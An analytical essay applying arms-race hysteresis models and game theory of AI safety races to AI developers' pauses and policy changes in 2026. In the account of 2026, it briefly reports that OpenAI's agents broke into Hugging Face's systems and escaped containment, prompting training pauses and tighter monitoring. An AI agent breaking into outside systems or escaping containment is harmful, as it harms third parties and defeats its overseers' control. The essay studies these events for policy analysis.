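An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a small precaution, such as a telephone call between defence ministers, but not a mobilisation. ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation that records political violence worldwide, urges researchers "to stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". It expresses more confidence in short-term warnings based on recent patterns than in forecasts of new wars one to 30 years ahead. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reverse a slow build-up, because doing so usually takes more than a few weeks. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) proposes searching news flows for accelerating activity, clustering and growing correlations. To be convincing, such an observatory would have to publish its alarms in advance and count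 the false ones.

### Measuring the reactions and the slack

An analyst could study what makes restraint stable instead of waiting for fluctuations to grow. In the arms equations with a curved response, stability depends mainly on the slope of each nation's reaction, which is how much one nation adds when its rival adds one unit. For two identical nations, combined arms recover from a disturbance at a rate of one minus the slope. With k = 2, the slope is zero without any grievance, 0.53 at a grievance of 0.10, and 0.84 at 0.13, shortly before the fold at 0.135. The recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.47 and then to 0.16.

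The slope and the recovery rate are therefore two measures of the same thing, but researchers can look for the slope directly, for example by checking how much a government changed its plans after its rival announced a new weapon. They might learn more from a few well-documented cases than from decades of fluctuations. But it is hard to separate reactions to a rival from the effects of common causes and domestic pressures, which is why researchers have struggled to estimate Richardson's equations.

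In the equations, the correlation between the two nations' arms levels is also a possible warning sign. If shocks to the two nations are independent, this correlation at any moment equals the slope, so it rises from 0 to 0.53 to 0.84 in the example. Disturbances to the gap between the two levels fade at a rate of one plus the slope, so they fade faster as the fold approaches. Growing correlation between two rivals' budgets, with no growth in the gap, would therefore be a reason for concern. But a shared shock, such as the Cyprus crisis of 1974, would produce the same correlation and would have to be ruled out.

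A slope below one shows that restraint is stable against small disturbances, but not how large a disturbance it can survive. This slack can be measured in grievance or in arms. With k = 2 and a grievance of 0.10, grievance can rise by another 0.035 before restraint disappears. Even if grievance stays the same, a shock that adds about 0.36 units to both nations' arms takes them over the hilltop. Measuring either kind of slack requires knowing how the nations would react at levels of arms they have not yet reached, whereas measuring slowing down does not. War games, contingency plans and the behaviour of similar rivals might provide some evidence of those reactions.

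The model of 1913 gives such an estimate. The main pattern in the network had a strength of 6.01 and the fold was at 8.33, so on these figures peace was still stable and the war needed a trigger. But Morrison and colleagues chose α and β rather than estimating them, so the size of the slack is little more than an assumption. Raising α from 0.03 to about 0.042 would have eliminated it.

Their results about which relationships mattered most are more useful. Hostility between France and Germany and the alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary did most to increase the division, while Britain's ties to the continental powers did least. War took the least effort to start in a crisis that set France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, which is roughly what happened in 1914. These comparisons depend less on the exact position of the fold, and they identify relationships that diplomats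 could try to improve, whereas a rise in variance only indicates that something may be wrong.

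## Models in which AI developers settle on safety or on racing

AI developers who race to build the most capable system can gain time by skipping tests and other precautions. Most models of this race therefore treat careful development as restraint and careless development as racing. Whether a model has one or two stable outcomes under the same conditions often depends on what happens to the winner's prize after a disaster, and on whether one developer's caution makes a disaster less likely.

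### A race with a large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two developers that lasts W rounds. Safe work has a cost c and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. The developers share a small income b in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p.

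The paper compares average payoffs per round. If the prize is large enough, the costs and the small income hardly matter, and the payoffs in units of B/W are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

Here q = (1 − p)s. The factor 1 − p is the chance of avoiding disaster, and s appears because an unsafe developer wins the prize in fewer rounds.

Now suppose that many developers meet in random pairs and that the more profitable strategy spreads. If a share x of them is safe, a safe developer earns x/2 on average. An unsafe one earns qx + q(1 − x)/2, which equals q(1 + x)/2. Safety therefore spreads only if

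x > q/(1 − q)

Universal safety is stable when q is below 1/2, since the required share is then below 100%. Universal racing is stable for every p below 1, because a lone safe developer always loses the race and gets nothing.

With s = 1.5, the required share depends on the risk of disaster as follows:

| Probability of disaster, p | q | Safe share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 43% |
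| 0.7 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | safety cannot spread |

If almost all developers are safe at p = 0.8, they stay safe while p falls to 0.7. Below 0.67, unsafe developers earn more however many others are safe, so nearly all developers become unsafe. Raising p back to 0.8 does not reverse this, because safe behaviour then spreads only if at least 43% of developers are already safe. A technology that seems to be getting less dangerous could therefore start a race that continues after the danger returns.

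With a finite prize, racing does end if the danger is high enough. In one of the paper's examples, c = 1, b = 4, W = 100 and B = 10,000, and an unsafe developer has a 50% chance in each round of being found out and losing that round's income. The payoffs for these values imply that safety collapses when p falls below about 0.66, and that universal racing ends only when p rises above about 0.98.

Han and colleagues do not report this hysteresis, because they calculate how often each strategy appears in the long run. Developers in their model sometimes imitate a less successful rival or try a new strategy at random, so the population eventually leaves any state. It spends most of its time in safety if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78 in the example. At that value, the share of safe developers needed for safety to spread is exactly half. This resembles the Maxwell rule, in that the population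 switches at the same value of p in both directions. In a large population, however, it may take a very long time for enough developers to change strategy at random, and until then the population's state depends on its history.

The paper also finds that developers as a group earn more when all are safe than when all race if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 in the example. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, they tend towards racing even though they would gain from universal safety, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in that range. They warn that regulation could reduce welfare when p is below 0.33, but their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs, not harm to the public.

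Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move does not help a developer when the prize is large. By the time the developer responds, it is behind, and its rival wins.

### Who gets the prize after a disaster?

Averaging payoffs over rounds makes sense if a developer that finishes early can enter another race. If there is only one race, the total payoff matters instead, and s does not affect the comparison as long as unsafe developers win. Then q is 1 − p. At p = 0.8, the safe share needed falls from 43% to 25%, and safety collapses only when p is below 0.5.

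A more important assumption is that a safe developer gets nothing even when its unsafe rival suffers a disaster. If the survivor instead takes the whole prize, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns p, while an unsafe one facing the same rival earns q(1 + p)/2. With s = 1.5, universal racing is then stable only when p is below about 0.54, but universal safety still requires p above 0.67. No value of p makes both stable, so the hysteresis disappears. Between 0.54 and 0.67, some developers are safe and others are not. The same calculation shows that universal racing and universal safety are never both stable for any s above 1.

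The original assumption therefore fits an ordinary accident less well than a catastrophe that destroys the prize. When a company withdraws a faulty product, careful competitors gain its customers, but if a catastrophe ends the whole market, they have nothing to win. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm the safe rival. The thresholds for a large prize stay the same in that case, because the safe developer had already lost the race.

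### A model in which safety changes gradually

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n AI teams, each of which chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

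The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team chooses full safety whenever its formula gives more than 1.

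These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity, e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, although it is hard to see how a government could keep teams from learning about their own work.

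In this model, each case has a single symmetric equilibrium, and the risk changes continuously with μ and e, so it never jumps. Reducing enmity to its earlier level therefore restores the earlier level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which teams keep lowering their safety in response to one another, but the process stops at the equilibrium. Carelessness partly limits itself, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI is more likely to fail. When no team knows any capability, for example, the extra value of winning is the common safety level multiplied by e, so it shrinks as safety falls.

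### Firms that can slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed during a race, each choosing any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's capability.

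The result is easiest to see if the risk is a constant λ per unit of time whenever capability is ahead of safety. The paper calls it pacing when both firms advance at the speed of safety research. If both race instead, the growth of each firm's profit rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower than this, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing.

But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's capability rises anyway. Racing is therefore an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. When λ is between the two values, both pacing and racing are equilibria.

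In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If firms carry on as before whenever doing so is still an equilibrium, a race starts when λ falls below 0.5 and ends only when it rises above 1. Fudenberg and Koh keep the risk fixed, so this hysteresis follows from the added assumption about how firms choose between equilibria. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it would vanish if a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits. Faster safety research also narrows the gap. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible at lower levels of risk.

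Even when firms follow the pacing strategy, a temporary surge can start a permanent race. Suppose λ = 0.9 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Two equally capable firms that have moved ahead of safety research will pause if the research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, the lost growth and the risk during the pause outweigh the benefit of pausing, and both firms race from then on.

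A conditional commitment can also keep the firms pacing. Each firm advances at the speed of safety research as long as the other does, and races forever if the other goes faster. Below the upper cutoff, the threat to race is credible and keeps them pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

Hidden progress weakens the threat because a firm that can conceal new capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds. In the same example, the paper's formula implies that pacing can be sustained with a detection delay of up to 0.61 units of time when λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 when λ is 0.6, so the firms need to detect a breakaway much sooner when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay.

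*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. It shows that two rational firms will not race forever if the risk eventually outweighs the gains from continuing and each would immediately see the other stop. This is because once one has stopped, the other has less reason to continue. But if news of a stop arrives slowly, endless racing can be an equilibrium.

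The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may fear that its rival will never stop. In a simplified version of the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while intermediate trust allows either an immediate stop or a race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can initially make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. The model explains why the same conditions may lead to different outcomes, but because stopping is permanent, it doesn't explain hysteresis in both directions.

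### What people do in the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a similar race in pairs. Safe development advanced a player by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. After the first five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100. A winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the player's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

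Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% versions, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In unplanned analyses, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of unsafe play. When two players were level and a player had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would be unsafe next. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to be unsafe than those in front.

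These responses suggest that one side's racing encourages the other's, which is necessary for both safety and racing to be self-sustaining. But the researchers caution that the associations do not isolate the effect of a single move, because both players' earlier choices influence later ones. The results also do not show that either outcome persists after conditions change.

The experiment's payoffs allow such a test only at certain levels of risk. If developers could only be always safe or always unsafe, both outcomes would be stable for a maximum risk between about 51% and 92%. Allowing them to copy their rival after a safe or unsafe first move narrows this range to about 65–76%, according to a calculation from the payoffs. The experiment's three versions, with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, all fall outside the narrower range. This agrees with the paper's results, in which racing is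 the equilibrium at 10% and 60% and conditional safety is the equilibrium at 90%. To look for hysteresis, researchers could start some pairs at high risk and others at low risk, move them all to 70%, and see whether the two groups continued to behave differently.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models make the decisions. The language models adopt more extreme policies than people do, so simulations with them may exaggerate how sharply human developers would switch between safety and racing.

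### When only one outcome remains

A large enough prize can make racing the only equilibrium, but not simply because it is large. In the model by Han and colleagues, doubling a prize that already dominates the payoffs doubles the value of every outcome and changes no decision, because an unsafe developer loses only its winnings in a disaster.

As an invented example, suppose a disaster also causes a fixed loss of 100 and has a probability of 0.2. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, B, and developers who make the same choice split it. Racing against a safe rival yields 0.8B − 20 on average, compared with 0.5B from staying safe, so safety cannot last if B is above about 67. Racing against an unsafe rival yields 0.4B − 20, compared with 0 from staying safe, so racing cannot last if B is below 50. Between 50 and 67, both safety and racing are stable. If the prize grows slowly,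 developers stay safe until it reaches about 67, but once they are racing, they continue until it falls below 50.

The risk of a shared catastrophe does not necessarily deter racing either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the shared loss cancels out when a developer compares moving first with moving second, so the choice depends on the fear of being overtaken. This is convincing if the rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. It fails if one developer's restraint reduces the danger, as it does when the leading firm pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game between two states to argue that racing is not inevitable, because self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting,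 harm to others from shared risk, and the contest itself. This could help a government judge which of these a policy would change.

Enforceable rules can remove the racing equilibrium, but the penalty has to be large compared with the prize. In the model by Han and colleagues, a developer caught being unsafe loses only one round's income. That loss hardly matters when the prize is large and close, but it can be decisive when the prize is distant and developers depend on current income. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, and only always-safe and always-unsafe developers, both outcomes are stable at some levels of risk if the chance of detection is below about 15% per round, but at no level of risk if it is higher.

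A regulator could deter racing for a large prize by disqualifying unsafe winners and awarding the prize to a safe rival. At p = 0.7, a chance of disqualification above about 21% would make universal racing unstable.

A temporary rule can have a lasting effect when safety and racing are both stable outcomes. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.8, safety would continue to spread after the rule was lifted if the rule had led more than 43% of developers to act safely. At p = 0.6, developers would return to racing once the rule ended.

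*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models whether governments would join an international agreement, comply with it and restart development afterwards. It assumes that inspection findings are truthful and public, and it uses illustrative values for national interests and monitoring costs, so it cannot predict whether a particular agreement would hold. It also does not cover repeated renewals or renegotiation, although governments may act differently when an agreement is about to expire.

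A developer far enough ahead may choose safety whatever its rivals do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the top team can choose full safety if it has a known lead of at least e. In a race of 100 rounds with s = 1.5, an unsafe rival starting from zero needs about 67 rounds to finish, so a safe leader with more than 33 rounds of progress still wins. A large lead does not always make a developer choose safety, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader far ahead of safety research may prefer to keep racing rather than wait for the research to catch up.

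### A handful of companies and two states

The formula for the safe share assumes a large population of developers that copy whatever pays best. In a small group, an unsafe developer has an advantage because it faces more safe rivals than a safe developer does. Suppose s = 1.5 and p = 0.8, and each developer meets every other in a two-way race. Safety then pays better than racing only if at least four of five developers, or three of four, are safe. With two or three developers, a single unsafe one always does better than the others, so imitation leads everyone to race.

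Safety is also harder to sustain when more developers compete in the same race, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. With p = 0.8 and a large population, the required share of safe developers rises from 43% in races between two developers to 90% in races between three. With four, universal safety is no longer stable. Han and colleagues likewise find that the risk needed to favour safety in the long run rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

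But the leaders of a few large companies do not have to copy whoever did best last time. They can anticipate how their rivals will react and make their own restraint conditional. For two such developers, the payoffs at p = 0.8 form a stag hunt, so mutual safety is an equilibrium even though imitation would lead them away from it. The required share of 43% then becomes a required probability, and each developer stays safe if it thinks the other is more than 43% likely to do so.

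This interpretation also suits two leading states, where the share choosing safety could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government bargains with its own companies as well as with the other state, and the companies may not want what their government wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* does not solve for the choices of companies and governments together, so a state in its model could sign an agreement, but the model would leave out how that state's companies respond.

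## What AI developers' conduct in 2026 shows

If safety and racing are both stable outcomes for AI developers, one developer's restraint should depend on whether its rivals also hold back. A small change in conditions should sometimes cause a large change in conduct, and the new conduct should continue after its cause has gone. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on each point. That year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, withdrew old promises, made new ones and paused parts of their work.

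### A pledge that came to depend on competitors

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for limiting catastrophic risk, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new rules, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*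 (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, issued in July.

Readers disputed how much had changed. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive".

Such a move can matter even if it has no effect at first. Suppose developer A holds back whatever the others do, B holds back if at least one other does, C if at least two others do, and D only if all three others do. If nobody is holding back, A starts, B joins A, and C and D follow, so restraint by all four is the only stable outcome. Now suppose A, like B, holds back only if at least one other does. This creates a second stable outcome, in which everyone races. If all four are already holding back, nothing changes. But if B, C and D all race for a month, A races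 too, and then nobody has a reason to hold back again.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On that account, Anthropic began a four-month delay at about the time it dropped its promise to pause. An analyst who treated the February revision as a jump from restraint to racing would have misread the company's conduct.

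### The pauses, and what rivals launched meanwhile

The main cases of restraint, as the companies describe them, are these:

| Start | Developer | What it held back | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | June |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October |
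| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| By 26 October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | January, or later |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | When it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI said it paused in August because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. The September pause followed another containment failure. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed once OpenAI had tested its defences and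 repaired the weaknesses it found. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because it had done worse in safety tests.

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

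Rivals kept launching models during these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and two more models on 9 November, while its own pretraining was on hold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These launches are weak evidence of how anyone responded to a pause, because companies usually train and test a model for months before launching it.

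### Dependent in words, less so in deeds

The companies say that restraint depends on rivals. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common standards and limits on the rate of progress would need other companies, and international limits would need governments. Anthropic could take the first step alone because giving evaluators access takes some effort and reduces secrecy but barely slows the company down.

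Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that step, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. In November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It argued that without shared standards, the more cautious developers would be at "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. OpenAI also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

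Yet both companies held back without any such assurance. In August Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate, but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI paused again in September and shelved a model about a week after Anthropic launched a new one. So the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind at least overstated the difficulty in February, when they doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

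The two kinds of evidence are consistent if short pauses need little trust and long ones need a lot. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader chooses more safety the further ahead it is. A leading developer can therefore give up part of its lead whatever its rivals do, but it could not delay for a year.

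Restraint might also spread through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, safety at one company makes safety more attractive to others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates mention a practice only to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of its value. He adds that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to stay in front.

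### Sudden changes with sudden causes

OpenAI's pauses were sudden, but they followed sudden incidents, and pausing some kinds of training for two weeks is a fairly proportionate response to a security failure.

Amodei's appeal in September is harder to classify. He gave two reasons. One was a gradual change, that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the July incident. One would expect a slow build-up followed by a trigger near a fold, but people also often change their minds this way when evidence simply accumulates.

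The delay in pretraining is the best candidate for a change without a sudden cause, but it is modest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to security and safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees, but that smaller-scale research continues.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's rule and 360 to 540 days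 under Amodei's proposal. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

A fixed wait matters more if self-improvement speeds up. In an invented example, the first generation takes 180 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the first six generations take about 354 days and the next six take less than six days. With a 14-day wait added to each generation, the first six take about a quarter longer, while the next six take about 90 days. Amodei accordingly compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

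### Why 2026 offers no test of hysteresis

OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks. In the landscape picture from the cusp model, incidents pushed the company partway up the side of the racing valley, and it rolled back. This would happen whether or not a second valley lay beyond the hill, so the quick return to training is not evidence either way.

Some changes have lasted longer. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI blocked internet access in the environments where it resumed training. But the main reason for these measures remains, so we cannot yet tell whether they show hysteresis. Models became steadily more capable in 2026, and METR reported in November that Anthropic's were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

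The February revision could later provide a test for hysteresis. Anthropic said it made the change because competitors were moving ahead. If they fell well behind and the company still did not restore its pledge, the change would have outlasted its cause. Even then, companies' usual reluctance to restore a burdensome promise would be a simpler explanation than a second stable state.

### Other explanations for the same record

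Several accounts could explain why developers held back in 2026, and they predict different things:

| Account | When one developer slows down | When the cause has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | Little happens until enough others join, then most do | Restraint continues |
| Shared shock | Rivals change only if the same news affects them | Each returns to its old pace once it has dealt with the problem |
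| Spending a lead | Rivals catch up, and the leader's restraint shrinks | Restraint follows the size of the lead |
| Publicity | Rivals match the statement but not the conduct | Statements follow the audience |

OpenAI paused twice, and no general slowdown followed. In the account with two stable states, safety spreads only once the share of safe developers is high enough, and one or two companies pausing for a few weeks may have fallen short of that share. A defender of the account could say the same after any pause that failed to spread, so the account could be proved wrong only if someone named the required share in advance.

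A shared shock explains September better. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, about a week before Amodei's essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks. The two companies were moving in the same direction before either could have copied the other's announcement. In November, too, OpenAI's statement came a few hours after Amodei's second essay, but Pachocki had published its central idea eight days earlier. Direct influence is most plausible for the promise about evaluators, because OpenAI adopted that specific measure after Anthropic announced it.

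The July incident is only a partial explanation, because Google heard the same news and kept launching models. A developer that had not suffered the incident itself may have had less to repair or been less worried.

The idea that leading developers use their lead to slow down fits the February policy, which makes a pause depend on having a lead. It also fits the delays to Mythos and the next model, each of which was shorter than or similar to the leads Amodei describes. This idea requires only one equilibrium. If there is only one, restraint should shrink gradually as rivals catch up and grow again if rivals fall behind. Outsiders can't yet check this because they have no agreed measure of the lead.

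It is reasonable to suspect a publicity motive. Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and will not see the day it starts, while paid products arrived on schedule. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that some readers dismissed even the September essay as marketing ahead of the share sale.

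But Anthropic had disclosed the delay before the essay appeared, listing it as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. OpenAI also gave up a launch that customers would have noticed. Publicity may explain how the companies timed and described their restraint, but it explains less convincingly why they held back at all.

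A cleaner test would use a delay unrelated to safety. If a data-centre fire or a patent dispute held up one developer for two months, its rivals would learn nothing new about danger. If they then took longer over testing, the most likely reason would be that the pressure on them had eased. This would show that developers influence one another, but not that a second stable state exists.

### Governments as rivals

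Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development of AI and preserve American dominance. One would expect both reactions if each side's progress makes the other keener to race, but also if the two governments intended to race anyway.

The agreements reached so far impose few obligations. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Amodei says called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show how fast the other side is training new models. Governments would need to know that before making their own restraint conditional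 on the other side's.

Amodei wants any slowdown to keep America ahead, so he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In stag hunt terms, these restrictions make it less risky for the United States to show restraint alone, because China would take longer to catch up. They also give China a grievance, which in Richardson's equations leads it to arm. It is uncertain which effect is larger.

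By the end of November, the two companies had proposed limits but were not yet observing common ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the proposals. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block the training or release of a model. OpenAI wants an agreement between developers, but does not say who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A developer should ask for common rules whether it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. An established company might also ask for them in the hope of burdening smaller rivals, a motive that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, warns about.

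### Indicators to follow

Some features of developers' conduct could show whether their restraint is becoming more fragile.

Release clauses, which free a company from a commitment in its safety policy if its rivals advance, are the easiest indicator to track. Any researcher can count them in published policies, and Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its own. An increase in their number would suggest that one developer's racing had become more likely to set off another's. Researchers would need to count promises to match a rival's restraint separately, because these can help restraint spread.

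Such counts favour companies that make no commitments, since their policies need no release clauses. Policies also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July. A company may also have more than one policy. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework separate from its main one to comply with a Californian law.

Anyone can use launch dates to measure the time between a rival's launch and a company's own. These gaps should shrink if developers are hurrying to answer each other, but they also shrink when everyone launches more often. If Google made four launches at random times in five weeks, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one in the two weeks after any launch by Anthropic, even if Google ignored Anthropic. Researchers would therefore have to compare the real gaps with those expected by chance. An embedded evaluator could do better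 by recording planned launch dates and noting whether the company brought them forward after a rival's announcement.

Launch dates also don't reflect research that stays inside a company. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The race could then speed up even as launches became less frequent.

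Testing time before release is a closer measure of safety. Evaluators and companies could publish the number of days outside evaluators had access to the finished model, along with any tests the company dropped or shortened. A long interval before release may reflect a shortage of computing power rather than careful testing, and a short one may reflect better tools. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a model can do harm before this testing ends. Amodei therefore also wants risk assessments before training and before internal use.

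The quality of evaluators' access matters as much as its length. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators, but says neither gives them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

A record of whether pauses end when their stated conditions are met would also be useful. If competition determines when pauses end, they should end soon after a rival's launch, whether or not their conditions have been met. In August OpenAI said that it would keep its largest run on hold until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August but had set no figure that an outsider could check.

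After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

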